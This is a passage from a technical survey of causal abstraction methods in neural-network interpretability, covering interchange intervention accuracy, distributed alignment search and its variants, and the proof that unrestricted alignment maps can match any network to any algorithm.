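IIA is one way to turn the all-or-nothing definition into a graded one. Geiger and colleagues define a family of such measures, called *approximate abstraction*. Each combines a similarity measure that compares the network's translated state with the algorithm's state, a probability distribution over the interventions, and a statistic that summarises the similarity scores in one number. We can also set a cutoff and count the algorithm as an approximate abstraction if the number is above it. IIA scores similarity as 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores. Other studies compare the probabilities that a model gives to different answers, which also detects changes too small to alter the answer.

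The measured error can depend greatly on the choice of statistic. Geiger and colleagues compare a detailed model that adds any two whole numbers with a simple one that adds only multiples of ten, translating between them by rounding down to a multiple of ten. For 12 + 25 the models agree, since the sum 37 rounds to 30 and the simple model computes 10 + 20. For 17 + 25 they disagree, because 42 rounds to 40 but the simple model returns 30. The simple model is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. Averaged over all 100 pairs, the error is 4.5, while the worst error is 10.

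In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern start from the worst case. They measure the distance between the two high-level states that the exact definition requires to be equal, and take the largest distance over all permitted interventions and background conditions. If that largest distance is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction to within α. Setting α = 0 gives the exact definition.

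If we only score outputs as right or wrong, we learn very little about most networks from the worst case. A network that fails one swap in a million gets the same score as the copying circuit. But the average can hide the failures that matter most. If some value of a high-level variable comes up in 1% of sources and every swap involving it fails, IIA could still be 99%.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern also define versions in between. One averages over background conditions but keeps the worst intervention. Another also averages over the ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, weighted by likelihood, and then takes the worst high-level intervention. The three argue that excluding rare boundary cases is often the whole point of an abstraction. When we set a room to 70°F, for example, we don't consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest to get the right average. Applied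 to swaps, the second version would average separately over the sources that set B1 to 0 and those that set it to 1, then report the worse result. It would expose a rare value of B1 whose swaps always fail, which plain IIA could miss.

The right measure depends on the purpose. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation on some kinds of input, while errors on other inputs matter less.

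### Patching, mediation and scrubbing

Several well-known methods are special cases of this framework. *Activation patching* usually means the same as an interchange intervention, and Geiger and colleagues propose using the terms as synonyms, although some researchers also use "patching" for ablations. *Causal mediation analysis* measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen set of neurons. We change the input from x to x′, restore the values that the neurons had on x, and check whether the output returns to what it was on x. If it does, the neurons carry the whole effect, and the high-level model is a three-variable chain from input to neurons to output. *Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes only those swaps that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is right. To test the claim about B1, we would replace H1 and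 H2 with their values on a random input that has the same B1, and replace whatever the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from unrelated inputs. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after the swaps. Because we use the hypothesis only to choose the source inputs and never intervene on the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues represent scrubbing by a very simple high-level model, whose only internal variable records whether the scrubbing has taken place.

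Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, compare causal scrubbing, the interchange method and a third approach that checks each computational step locally. They show that each method accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects.

### Where an interpretation holds and where it fails

An IIA of 78% might come from small errors spread over all inputs, or from an interpretation that is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) present a method for distinguishing these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly and choose a candidate alignment. They then link two inputs if the swap works with either one as the base and the other as the source. Next they search for large groups of inputs in which at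 least 98% of the pairs are linked. Finding the largest fully linked group is computationally intractable in general, so their search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and adds one input at a time. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. This step matters because a group selected for successful swaps will have a high IIA by construction.

In the copying circuit, the method would find two groups of eight inputs, one in which the first pair matches and one in which it differs. All swaps within a group agree, and all swaps between groups fail. B1 never varies within a group, so the agreement there is not evidence that D1 plays the role of B1. A high score within a group is informative only if the variable takes different values in that group.

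Li and colleagues apply the method in three settings, and this caution applies more to some than to others. In the first, a logic task, they fine-tuned GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model, to judge whether "(o1 and o2) or o3" is true. Each of o1, o2 and o3 is a condition on whether two tokens in the prompt are equal or different. The model reached 99.7% accuracy. The formula "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)" always has the same truth value, so accuracy cannot show which of the two the model computes.

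The researchers began with a hypothesis that contained only the final answer. Using distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns by gradient descent where in the activations to make the swap, they found a site in layer 7 with an IIA of about 78%. Their method split the inputs there into those for which "o1 and o2" is false and those for which it is true. When it is false, the answer depends only on o3, which suggests that the site holds o3 and not the full answer. The size of the score fits this reading. If the three conditions are independent and each is true half the time, a site that held only o3 would fail 3 swaps in 16, for an IIA of about 81%. (When "o1 and o2" is true the answer is always "true", so the success of swaps within that group means little.)

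Li and colleagues then added "o1 and o2" to the hypothesis as a separate variable. They found a site for it with nearly perfect IIA, and an earlier site in layer 5 with partial IIA. Splitting the inputs at the earlier site separated them according to o1. They conclude that the model follows the first formula. The failed test was useful because its pattern of failures pointed to a variable that the hypothesis lacked.

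In the second setting, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, is given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled the cup?" The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the name from that position. The model answered over 98% of the questions correctly, but when Li and colleagues swapped the whole activation vector at the last token in layer 15, only 24% of pairs among 512 prompts had a link. The well-interpreted group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already inspected each position in 2025 and found that the hypothesis works at the ends of the list and fails in the middle.

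This result is more informative than the split in the copying circuit, because the position still varies within the group. It also held on new prompts. A classifier that used only the position of the statement picked out prompts with an IIA of 90%. One that used features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features with only a few active at a time, reached 98%. So the model's activations contain information beyond the position about where the hypothesis holds.

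In the third setting, Li and colleagues tried to isolate the language spoken in a city from its country, time zone and other facts in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They used a version of DAS that also penalises changes to the other facts. On new examples, IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs had a link. The method found one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%, and a remainder with a very low IIA. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer unchanged, so a site with no effect would pass the same test. Li and colleagues conclude that the site separates a few large language groups without representing language in general.

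The method also needs a task and a candidate alignment to start from. Li and colleagues tested it mostly on hypotheses with a single variable. They expect that with several interacting variables, errors may accumulate and make it hard to find large groups with a high IIA.

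## Finding variables spread across many neurons

In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, H1 and H2 hold only the comparison of the first pair. In trained networks, neurons tend to contribute to several variables at once, partly because there are too few neurons for each variable to have its own. A layer can hold more features than it has neurons if only a few features are active at a time, an arrangement called *superposition*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that superposition makes features interfere with each other and single neurons respond to several different things.

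Swapping whole neurons works badly in such a network. If a neuron carries part of B1 and part of B2, a swap moves some of each, and the network may fail the test even though it computes both. An *alignment map* avoids this problem. It is an invertible function that re-describes a layer's activations in new coordinates, which we then assign to the algorithm's variables instead of the neurons.

### A logical AND hidden by a rotation

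Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that computes logical AND. It outputs 1 if its inputs x1 and x2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Its two middle neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

N1 = 0.94 x1 + 0.34 x2

N2 = −0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

(0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees.) The output neuron computes 1.28 N1 + 0.60 N2, which always equals x1 + x2, and returns 1 if the result is 2.

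| x1, x2 | N1, N2 | After rotating back | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94, −0.34 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34, 0.94 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28, 0.60 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The hypothesis is that the network stores x1 in a variable V1 and x2 in a variable V2, then takes their AND. Suppose we match V1 with N1 and V2 with N2. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and swap V1. In the algorithm, V1 becomes 1 and V2 is already 1, so the output is 1. In the network, N1 goes from 0.34 to 0.94 while N2 stays at 0.94. The weighted sum is 1.77, so the output is 0 and the test fails. When we swap N1 for all 16 pairs of base and source, the network's output matches the algorithm's 13 times. This gives an IIA of 81%, barely above the 75% that an inert site would score. A version of the example with a threshold fails in the same way, so the strict test for exactly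 2 isn't the cause.

With an alignment map, the swap has four steps:

1. We run the network on both inputs and record the middle layer: (0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.94, −0.34) on the source.
2. We rotate both vectors back by 20 degrees, which gives (0, 1) and (1, 0).
3. We replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, which gives (1, 1).
4. We undo the re-description by rotating forward again, which gives (1.28, 0.60), and run the rest of the network. The weighted sum is 2 and the output is 1, as the algorithm predicts.

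This is a *distributed interchange intervention*. Changing one coordinate changed both neurons. All 16 pairs now agree, because the edited layer always matches the one the network would compute from the source's x1 and the base's x2.

For a rotation, we can write the whole procedure in one line:

h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

Here h is the layer's activation vector, and the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace we want to swap. Multiplying the difference between the source and base activations by Rᵀ gives its components along those directions, and multiplying the result by R turns it back into a change in the neurons. The components of h perpendicular to the swapped directions keep their base values.

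The map must be invertible so that the new description loses nothing. Geiger and colleagues prove that re-describing a network with any invertible map gives an exact transformation of it. They also explain why such edits count as interventions, although N1 and N2 still depend partly on the base. They compare such an edit to changing the tens digit of a whole-number variable to 7. This does not set the variable to a fixed value, because the other digits can still vary. But the digits behave like separate variables, since we can change the tens and the hundreds in either order, and a second change to the tens overrides the first.

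### Learning the map

For the AND network we know the angle. For a trained network we don't, and a layer may have thousands of dimensions. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the rotation by gradient descent, the usual method for training networks:

1. We choose a variable in the algorithm, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions, k. In a language model we also choose a position in the prompt.
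2. We start with an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the layer's activation space without stretching it. The first k new coordinates stand for the variable.
3. We draw a base and a source, swap the variable in the algorithm, and record the algorithm's output as the target.
4. We make the matching distributed swap in the network and compute the cross-entropy, which for a single target is −log of the probability that the network gives to it.
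5. We adjust the matrix to lower the cross-entropy, leaving the network's weights and the algorithm unchanged, and repeat with new pairs.
6. We measure IIA on pairs that we did not use for training.

We train with cross-entropy rather than IIA because IIA only counts successes, and rotating the matrix slightly usually leaves that count unchanged. If several layers or values of k are plausible, we repeat the search for each.

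Testing on held-out pairs matters because the matrix was fitted to the training swaps. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), for example, scores its alignments on held-out pairs. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) goes further and reports a learned subspace only by its margin over baselines such as a random subspace. A good held-out score can still be a false positive.

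### From a toy task to a language model

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced DAS in 2023 with networks trained on hierarchical equality. For a network with 16 neurons per layer, the hypothesis that it computes both comparisons reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, 0.57 in the second and 0.50 in the third. The best alignment with unrotated neurons scored 0.73. A rival algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and leaves all comparisons to the last step, scored about 0.5 throughout. Geiger and colleagues computed these figures on the training pairs and reported the best of three runs. The figures show that a suitable rotation exists for those pairs, but not how well it works on other pairs.

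A perfect IIA can also mislead us about what a subspace contains. The same paper examines a BERT model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". One subspace had an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word entails the second". But this subspace splits into two smaller ones, one for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The layer seems to store the two words separately instead of the relation between them. In hierarchical equality, the subspace for the first comparison does appear to hold the comparison itself, because a search inside it for the first object's identity gave only chance-level scores.

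Choosing k by trial and error becomes impractical in large models, because a layer with 1,024 dimensions would in principle need 1,024 searches. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. Each new coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of its value comes from the source. The weights fall off gradually at a boundary, so gradient descent can shift it. The boundary sharpens during training until every weight is close to 0 or 1.

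They applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked the model to say yes only if an item's price fell between two given amounts, which it did correctly 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| Algorithm's internal variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
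| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of limits, stored together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The gap between the algorithms is wider when they are compared with the random rotations. The first two beat their baselines by about 0.4, and the last two by only about 0.1. In the successful runs, each variable needed 5 to 10% of the layer's dimensions. The rotation for the lower limit also worked for new prices. Trained on a range from $5.49 to $8.49, it scored 0.95 on a range from $2.51 to $5.51 without further training.

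Wu and colleagues caution that a low IIA does not prove that a variable is absent. The network may encode the variable in a way that no rotation isolates, or the right algorithm may not be among those tested.

### Methods since 2025

By 2025 researchers had many ways of re-describing a layer but no common test for comparing them. *MIB* supplied one, with four tasks and five models. One of its two tracks compares how well methods locate an algorithm's variables, and DAS did best. The features of sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. This may be partly because sparse autoencoders, unlike DAS, learn features without reference to any algorithm and are only approximately invertible, since in practice they never reconstruct the activations perfectly.

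The main drawback of DAS is the amount of computation needed to search many layers. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) search first and learn rotations afterwards, if at all. They swap the activations at each candidate site between many pairs of inputs and record how the network's output changes. They do the same for each variable of the algorithm, then match sites to variables with similar effects. The matching uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible.

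One test of this used an *MIB* task in which Gemma-2-2B answers multiple-choice questions. The algorithm first finds the position of the correct answer, then looks up the letter at that position.

| Method | IIA, position | IIA, letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned selection of neurons | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 14 |
| Learned selection of sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 15 |
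| Learned selection of principal components | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 15 |
| PLOT with principal components | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 68 |
| PLOT to choose the layer, then DAS | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 25 |
| DAS at every layer | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 510 |

Principal components are the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. DAS has the best average, but most of its advantage comes from the position variable. For the letter variable, both methods based on principal components do better than DAS. Using PLOT to choose the layer keeps nearly all of DAS's accuracy and takes about a twentieth of the time.

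Chang and colleagues also revisited hierarchical equality. Without any rotation, PLOT reached an average IIA of 0.993 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.997 for DAS. This weakens the original argument that the task needs a rotation. The 2023 brute-force search tried only windows of adjacent neurons, so it may have missed good combinations. But PLOT does more than swap neurons. It weights each selected neuron separately and multiplies the change by an adjustable strength, so a neuron's new value can fall short of its source value or exceed it.

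DAS also needs a target answer for every pair of prompts. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) removes the need for curated pairs. The researcher specifies which answers a variable can produce and which of them a swap should yield, and the method takes the expected answers from the model itself. It performs about as well as supervised alignment on *MIB*.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) combines DAS with further tests to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" At the last token, just before the feedforward part of layer 18, the researchers could swap the starting month or the number of months with an IIA above 95%. Immediately after the feedforward part, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and a subspace for the answer appeared, with an IIA of up to 100%. This looks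 like direct evidence for a variable with twelve values, one for each month.

But when they transplanted the state from this question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8. Two questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. At that stage the network holds the sum but has not yet converted it into a month. DAS could not have shown this by itself, because 3 and 15 count as the same value in every test on the months task.

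DAS does not always succeed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in multi-digit arithmetic in two checkpoints of a language model. The learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, yet swapping their values produced the exact predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problems.

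### Is a rotation enough?

DAS in its usual form can isolate a variable only if the network encodes it in a linear subspace, such as a line or a plane within the layer's activation space. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the assumption that networks encode concepts this way. People sometimes use the term for the stronger claim that each concept has a single direction. Engels and colleagues showed in 2025 that the stronger claim is false in general, because pretrained language models have features that need at least two dimensions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. A circle still lies in a plane, so DAS can find it if k is at least 2.

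We cannot tell from the shape of an encoding whether a computation uses it. Feucht and colleagues found months encoded as a circle at the token that names the month. At the last token, where the model does the addition, they could not reliably find this circle until layers 22 to 25, after the addition at layer 18. The addition uses other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal numbers.

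The restriction to linear maps also keeps the test hard to pass. The copying circuit, whose output is D2, passes as the equality algorithm if we define B2 as "D1 equals D2", but it doesn't pass under any linear map. Take a base with D1 = 0 and a source with D1 = 1. Under the algorithm, swapping B1 should change the output from 1 to 0 if D2 is 1 in both inputs, and from 0 to 1 if D2 is 0 in both. A linear swap depends only on the difference between source and base, which is the same in the two cases, so it can't lower D2 in one and raise it in the other.

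Each layer starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily read information stored along a direction. This is a good reason to expect linear encodings, and there is also plenty of evidence for them. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that found linear structure for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness, syntax and other tasks, but note that all of these studies assumed linearity from the outset. The studies show that many variables have linear encodings, but provide little evidence about variables that the same methods would have missed.

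The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, an arrangement the researchers compare to the layers of an onion. If a symbol occurs at two positions, both occurrences lie on the same line, so no subspace holds one position without the other.

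In a second case, whether the encoding was linear depended on the choice of variable. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that a GPT model trained on the board game Othello encodes the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues then found a linear encoding by labelling each piece as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white.

Two claims from 2025 appear to contradict each other. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly, while Sutter and colleagues wrote of strong evidence for non-linear encoding. Both can be true because the second claim concerns neural networks more broadly, and the first is much narrower. It covers only pretrained large language models, which excludes the recurrent networks and the Othello model, and only variables with a demonstrated causal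 role. It is also limited to what researchers have found so far, mostly with linear tools.

Newer results have not settled whether models encode variables linearly. The subspaces in Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with linear encoding, and eight dimensions were enough for months and weekdays. The search for a carry variable failed, which might mean that the model encodes the carry non-linearly, but might equally mean that it has no such variable or that 1,024 training pairs were too few to learn the rotation.

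The strongest hint that some variables are encoded non-linearly comes from a competition based on *MIB*. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods with non-linear components located variables substantially better than earlier methods, as we would expect if some encodings were non-linear. But a more flexible map can also raise IIA without reflecting how the network works. Sutter and colleagues proved that with no limit on the map, any network can be matched to any algorithm.

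## The proof that any network can be matched to any algorithm

The philosopher Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion about physical objects in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the state that follows each one. If Putnam was right, we learn nothing about a brain from the claim that it runs a certain program, because a rock runs it too.

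### Rocks, walls and clocks

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through Putnam's argument with an example. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, since radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it. Call the states it passes through in the first minute s1, those in the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. If we map s1, s3, s5 and s7 to A, and s2, s4 and s6 to B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, exactly as the automaton does.

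Searle (2002) made the same point about the wall behind him in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a lecture first published in 1990. He argued that some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, so the wall is running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running every program.

Chalmers objected that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock did in those seven minutes. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from a state that counts as A to one that counts as B no matter how it got into the first. In slightly different weather, it might have ended up in a state with no label. Many automata also have states that a given run never reaches, and the mapping assigns no rock states to them.

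He then found a way around his own objection. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably steps through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we match the successive clock readings to the states that the automaton visits from its starting state. With the dial at 2, we match them to the states it visits from a state we have not yet used, and we continue until every state has a counterpart. Under this matching, the object reliably makes every transition, including those that never occur in the actual run. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input, although we have to run the automaton ourselves to work out the matching.

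As Geiger, Harding and Icard summarise it, Chalmers eventually answered by giving each state of the computation several components and requiring a separate part of the physical system for each, with matching causal relations. Searle also thought that a stricter definition that includes causal relations among program states could probably block the result about the wall, but his deeper objection was that a physical state counts as computational only relative to someone who interprets it that way. Shagrir (2012) argued in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that the stricter theories are still consistent with a weaker form of the problem.

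Constructive abstraction shares Chalmers's two requirements, that a system have separate parts and that it respond correctly to interventions. Alignment maps reopen the question of whether any network can be matched to any algorithm, because they let us redefine the network's parts before we test them.

### The theorem and its five conditions

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed the alignment map to be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that some map of this kind then makes the network and the algorithm agree on every interchange intervention, including recursive ones, as long as five conditions hold:

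1. We can list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never discards information about its input.
3. From every layer, the network can still give every possible answer. For each answer, some setting of that layer's activations makes the rest of the network prefer it to all others.
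4. The algorithm fits into the network. There are enough layers to compute its variables in the right order, with one neuron for each variable and at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, which means that it gives the same output as the algorithm on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, meets the second condition with probability 1 when its weights are random, assuming exact real-number arithmetic. Some networks fail it, such as the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, which has identical activations for the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 0. The third condition can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that this is rare in practice.

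The fifth condition limits what "any algorithm" means, so a network that adds does not implement subtraction. But if two algorithms compute the same function and both fit into the network, both pass. With unrestricted maps, we therefore learn nothing from interchange interventions that we could not learn by comparing outputs.

### How the proof works

The sixteen-input version of hierarchical equality is enough to show the idea. We number the inputs by reading their four digits as a binary number, so 1, 1, 0, 1 is number 13 and 0, 1, 1, 1 is number 7. Suppose a network solves the task and one of its layers has a different activation vector for each input. We want to show that this layer contains B1, the comparison of the first pair, however the network computes its answer.

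1. We choose a map that sends the layer's activations on input 13 to the coordinates (13, 13), those on input 7 to (7, 7), and so on. Each coordinate identifies the whole input by itself. We assign the first coordinate to B1 and leave the second unassigned. To translate the first coordinate into a value of B1, we look up the input: 13 means B1 = 1, and 7 means B1 = 0.
2. We swap B1, with input 13 as the base and input 7 as the source. The result is (7, 13). No ordinary run produces this pair, so we are still free to decide which activations it stands for.
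3. We work out the algorithm's answer. The 7 tells us that B1 is 0, and the 13 tells us that B2 is 0. They are equal, so the answer is "yes".
4. We pick an unused activation vector from which the rest of the network answers "yes", and let (7, 13) stand for that vector.

When we have done this for all 240 pairs of different inputs, the IIA is 100%. We never run out of unused vectors, even if the list of inputs is infinite. A small enough change to an activation vector leaves the network's answer unchanged, so a whole region of vectors produces each answer, and a region contains more points than any list can use up. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer and keeps the values of earlier variables in the spare coordinates for later use.

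The resulting map is a table of correct answers that we filled in by running the algorithm. The network served the same role as the clock and the dial, supplying only a distinct state for each input and some way of producing each answer.

The proof shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it. Sutter and colleagues describe the map as extreme overfitting, because constructing it requires perfect information about the network's states, and nothing guarantees that a map learned from limited data would work on new inputs. For text, each coordinate would also have to distinguish infinitely many strings, which requires numbers of unlimited precision. The practical question is whether gradient descent can find maps that also match networks to arbitrary algorithms.

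### The copying circuit passes

Some maps of this kind don't need a table. In the copying circuit, D1 compares the first pair, but C copies D2, which holds the whole answer. Matching D1 to B1 therefore gave an IIA of only 50%.

We now re-describe D1 and D2 using two new variables, B1 and B2. B1 is D1, and B2 is 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise. This map is invertible because D1 is B1, and D2 is 1 if B1 equals B2 and 0 otherwise.

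| D1, D2 | B1, B2 |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

We take the same base and source as before. On the base 1, 1, 0, 1, the circuit has D1 = 1 and D2 = 0, so B1 is 1 and B2 is 0. On the source 0, 1, 1, 1, it has D1 = 0 and D2 = 0, so B1 is 0. Swapping B1 into the base gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 0. In the second row of the table, these values correspond to D1 = 0 and D2 = 1. C copies D2, so the output changes from 0 to 1, as the algorithm predicts. The output matches the algorithm's prediction for all 256 pairs of base and source, whether we swap B1 or B2, so the IIA rises from 50% to 100%.

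We meant to change only the result of the first comparison, but the swap also changed D2, which is the final answer. To translate back from B1 and B2, we have to check whether they are equal, which is the last step of the algorithm. The circuit has no such step, and it passes because the map performs the check.

The theorem does not cover this circuit, since its sixteen inputs share only four combinations of D1 and D2. The circuit is still a useful test case for the replies to the theorem because its map is simple.

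### What gradient descent can find

Sutter and colleagues compared three families of maps: plain neurons, linear maps like those of DAS, and reversible neural networks. A reversible network can serve as an alignment map because we can run it backwards to recover its input exactly, and adding layers makes it more flexible. They trained the maps on interchange interventions and measured IIA on held-out interventions.

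The first experiments used networks trained on hierarchical equality, with each object represented as a list of four numbers. With linear maps, the IIA for the two comparisons fell substantially in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found in 2023. With the reversible maps, it was close to perfect in every layer. The earlier result had seemed to show where in the network the comparisons are, but that evidence disappears when the maps are more flexible.

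The reversible maps also worked on untrained networks. On equality networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five attempts. Simpler maps gradually caught up during training.

The language-model experiments used indirect object identification. A prompt such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task during training. Yet the reversible maps reached near-perfect IIA on untrained models of all four sizes.

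These results go further than the theorem, which requires the network to solve the task. The proof suggests why a network that fails the task can still be matched to the algorithm. In the sixteen-input example, only the sixteen ordinary runs depended on the network's own answers, and we filled in the other 240 entries ourselves. IIA measures accuracy on runs with a swap, so a flexible map can supply the right answers even if the network gets every ordinary prompt wrong.

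The one exception was the rival algorithm that stores the first object's identity. Its IIA stayed around 50% on trained equality networks, even with reversible maps. Sutter and colleagues checked whether the network had lost the information. They found no two identical hidden states among 1.28 million inputs, so the first object was still recoverable in principle. But in the third layer, the closest inputs with the same answer were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for the closest inputs with different answers. Training had pushed together states that the map must distinguish to match this algorithm. With 1.28 million training swaps, the map could not get above 55% even on those swaps. With only 1,000, it reached over 99% by memorising them, which is all that the theorem guarantees.

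The clearest test used networks whose algorithm the researchers already knew. Let P, Q and R each be a comparison of two objects. The formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always have the same truth value but different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the intermediate values of the first formula in its second layer, and another to hold those of the second formula. Then they tested each network for both algorithms.

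| Network trained to use | Linear maps, IIA for first formula | Linear maps, IIA for second formula | Reversible maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | almost no difference |
| Q and (P or R) | about 0.65 | about 1.00 | both perfect |

The linear maps identified the right algorithm each time, but the reversible maps did not distinguish it from the other algorithm, which was wrong by design.

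### Keeping the maps linear

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. In the cases above, linear maps picked out the right formula and did not give untrained Pythia models a perfect score, and they cannot make the copying circuit pass. Some researchers write the restriction into their definitions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, requires linear maps between each layer and the high-level variables, and limits their size so that they cannot stretch a vector.

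The restriction to linear maps is hard to justify. The definition of causal abstraction does not require it, and much of the evidence for linear encoding comes from methods that test only for linear encoding. If we insist on linear maps, we may miss variables that the network uses, such as those stored in the onion-like codes of small recurrent networks. If we allow any map, any network can be matched to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear encoding.

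Linear maps can also produce misleading matches. In the Pythia experiments, their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a linear map can imitate the proposed variable by combining causally unrelated features, and reports experiments in which some linear maps do so. Such a match does not prove that the real variable is absent, because the network may encode it non-linearly.

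### Charging for complexity

We could allow flexible maps but count a match that needs an eight-layer map for less than one that needs a rotation. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes the same reply to the older arguments, which it argues fail as a matter of computational complexity. The reply is appealing in the example of the clock and the dial, because if writing the labels takes as much work as running the automaton, the object has contributed nothing to the computation.

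The results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model suggest that the complexity of a map is informative. The model begins to succeed at the indirect object task around step 3,000 of training.

| Alignment map | IIA as the model trains |
|---|---|
| Linear | follows the model's accuracy, and is nearly perfect only at the end |
| Reversible, 1 or 2 layers | becomes perfect later in training |
| Reversible, 4 layers | mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
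| Reversible, 8 layers | near-perfect throughout, even before training |

We can use the simpler maps, but not the eight-layer map, to tell when the model learned the task, because the simpler maps succeed only after training has organised the activations suitably. As a control, we could train the same family of maps on an untrained copy of the network and count only how much better they do on the trained one. For the eight-layer maps, the improvement would be close to zero.

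There is no rule for how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers using probes had the same problem, since a powerful probe can memorise the labels and a weak one can miss information that is there. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorise. In 2020 Pimentel and colleagues measured the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity directly, while Voita and Titov used the length of the shortest description as the criterion. According to Sutter and colleagues, the field never settled the question.

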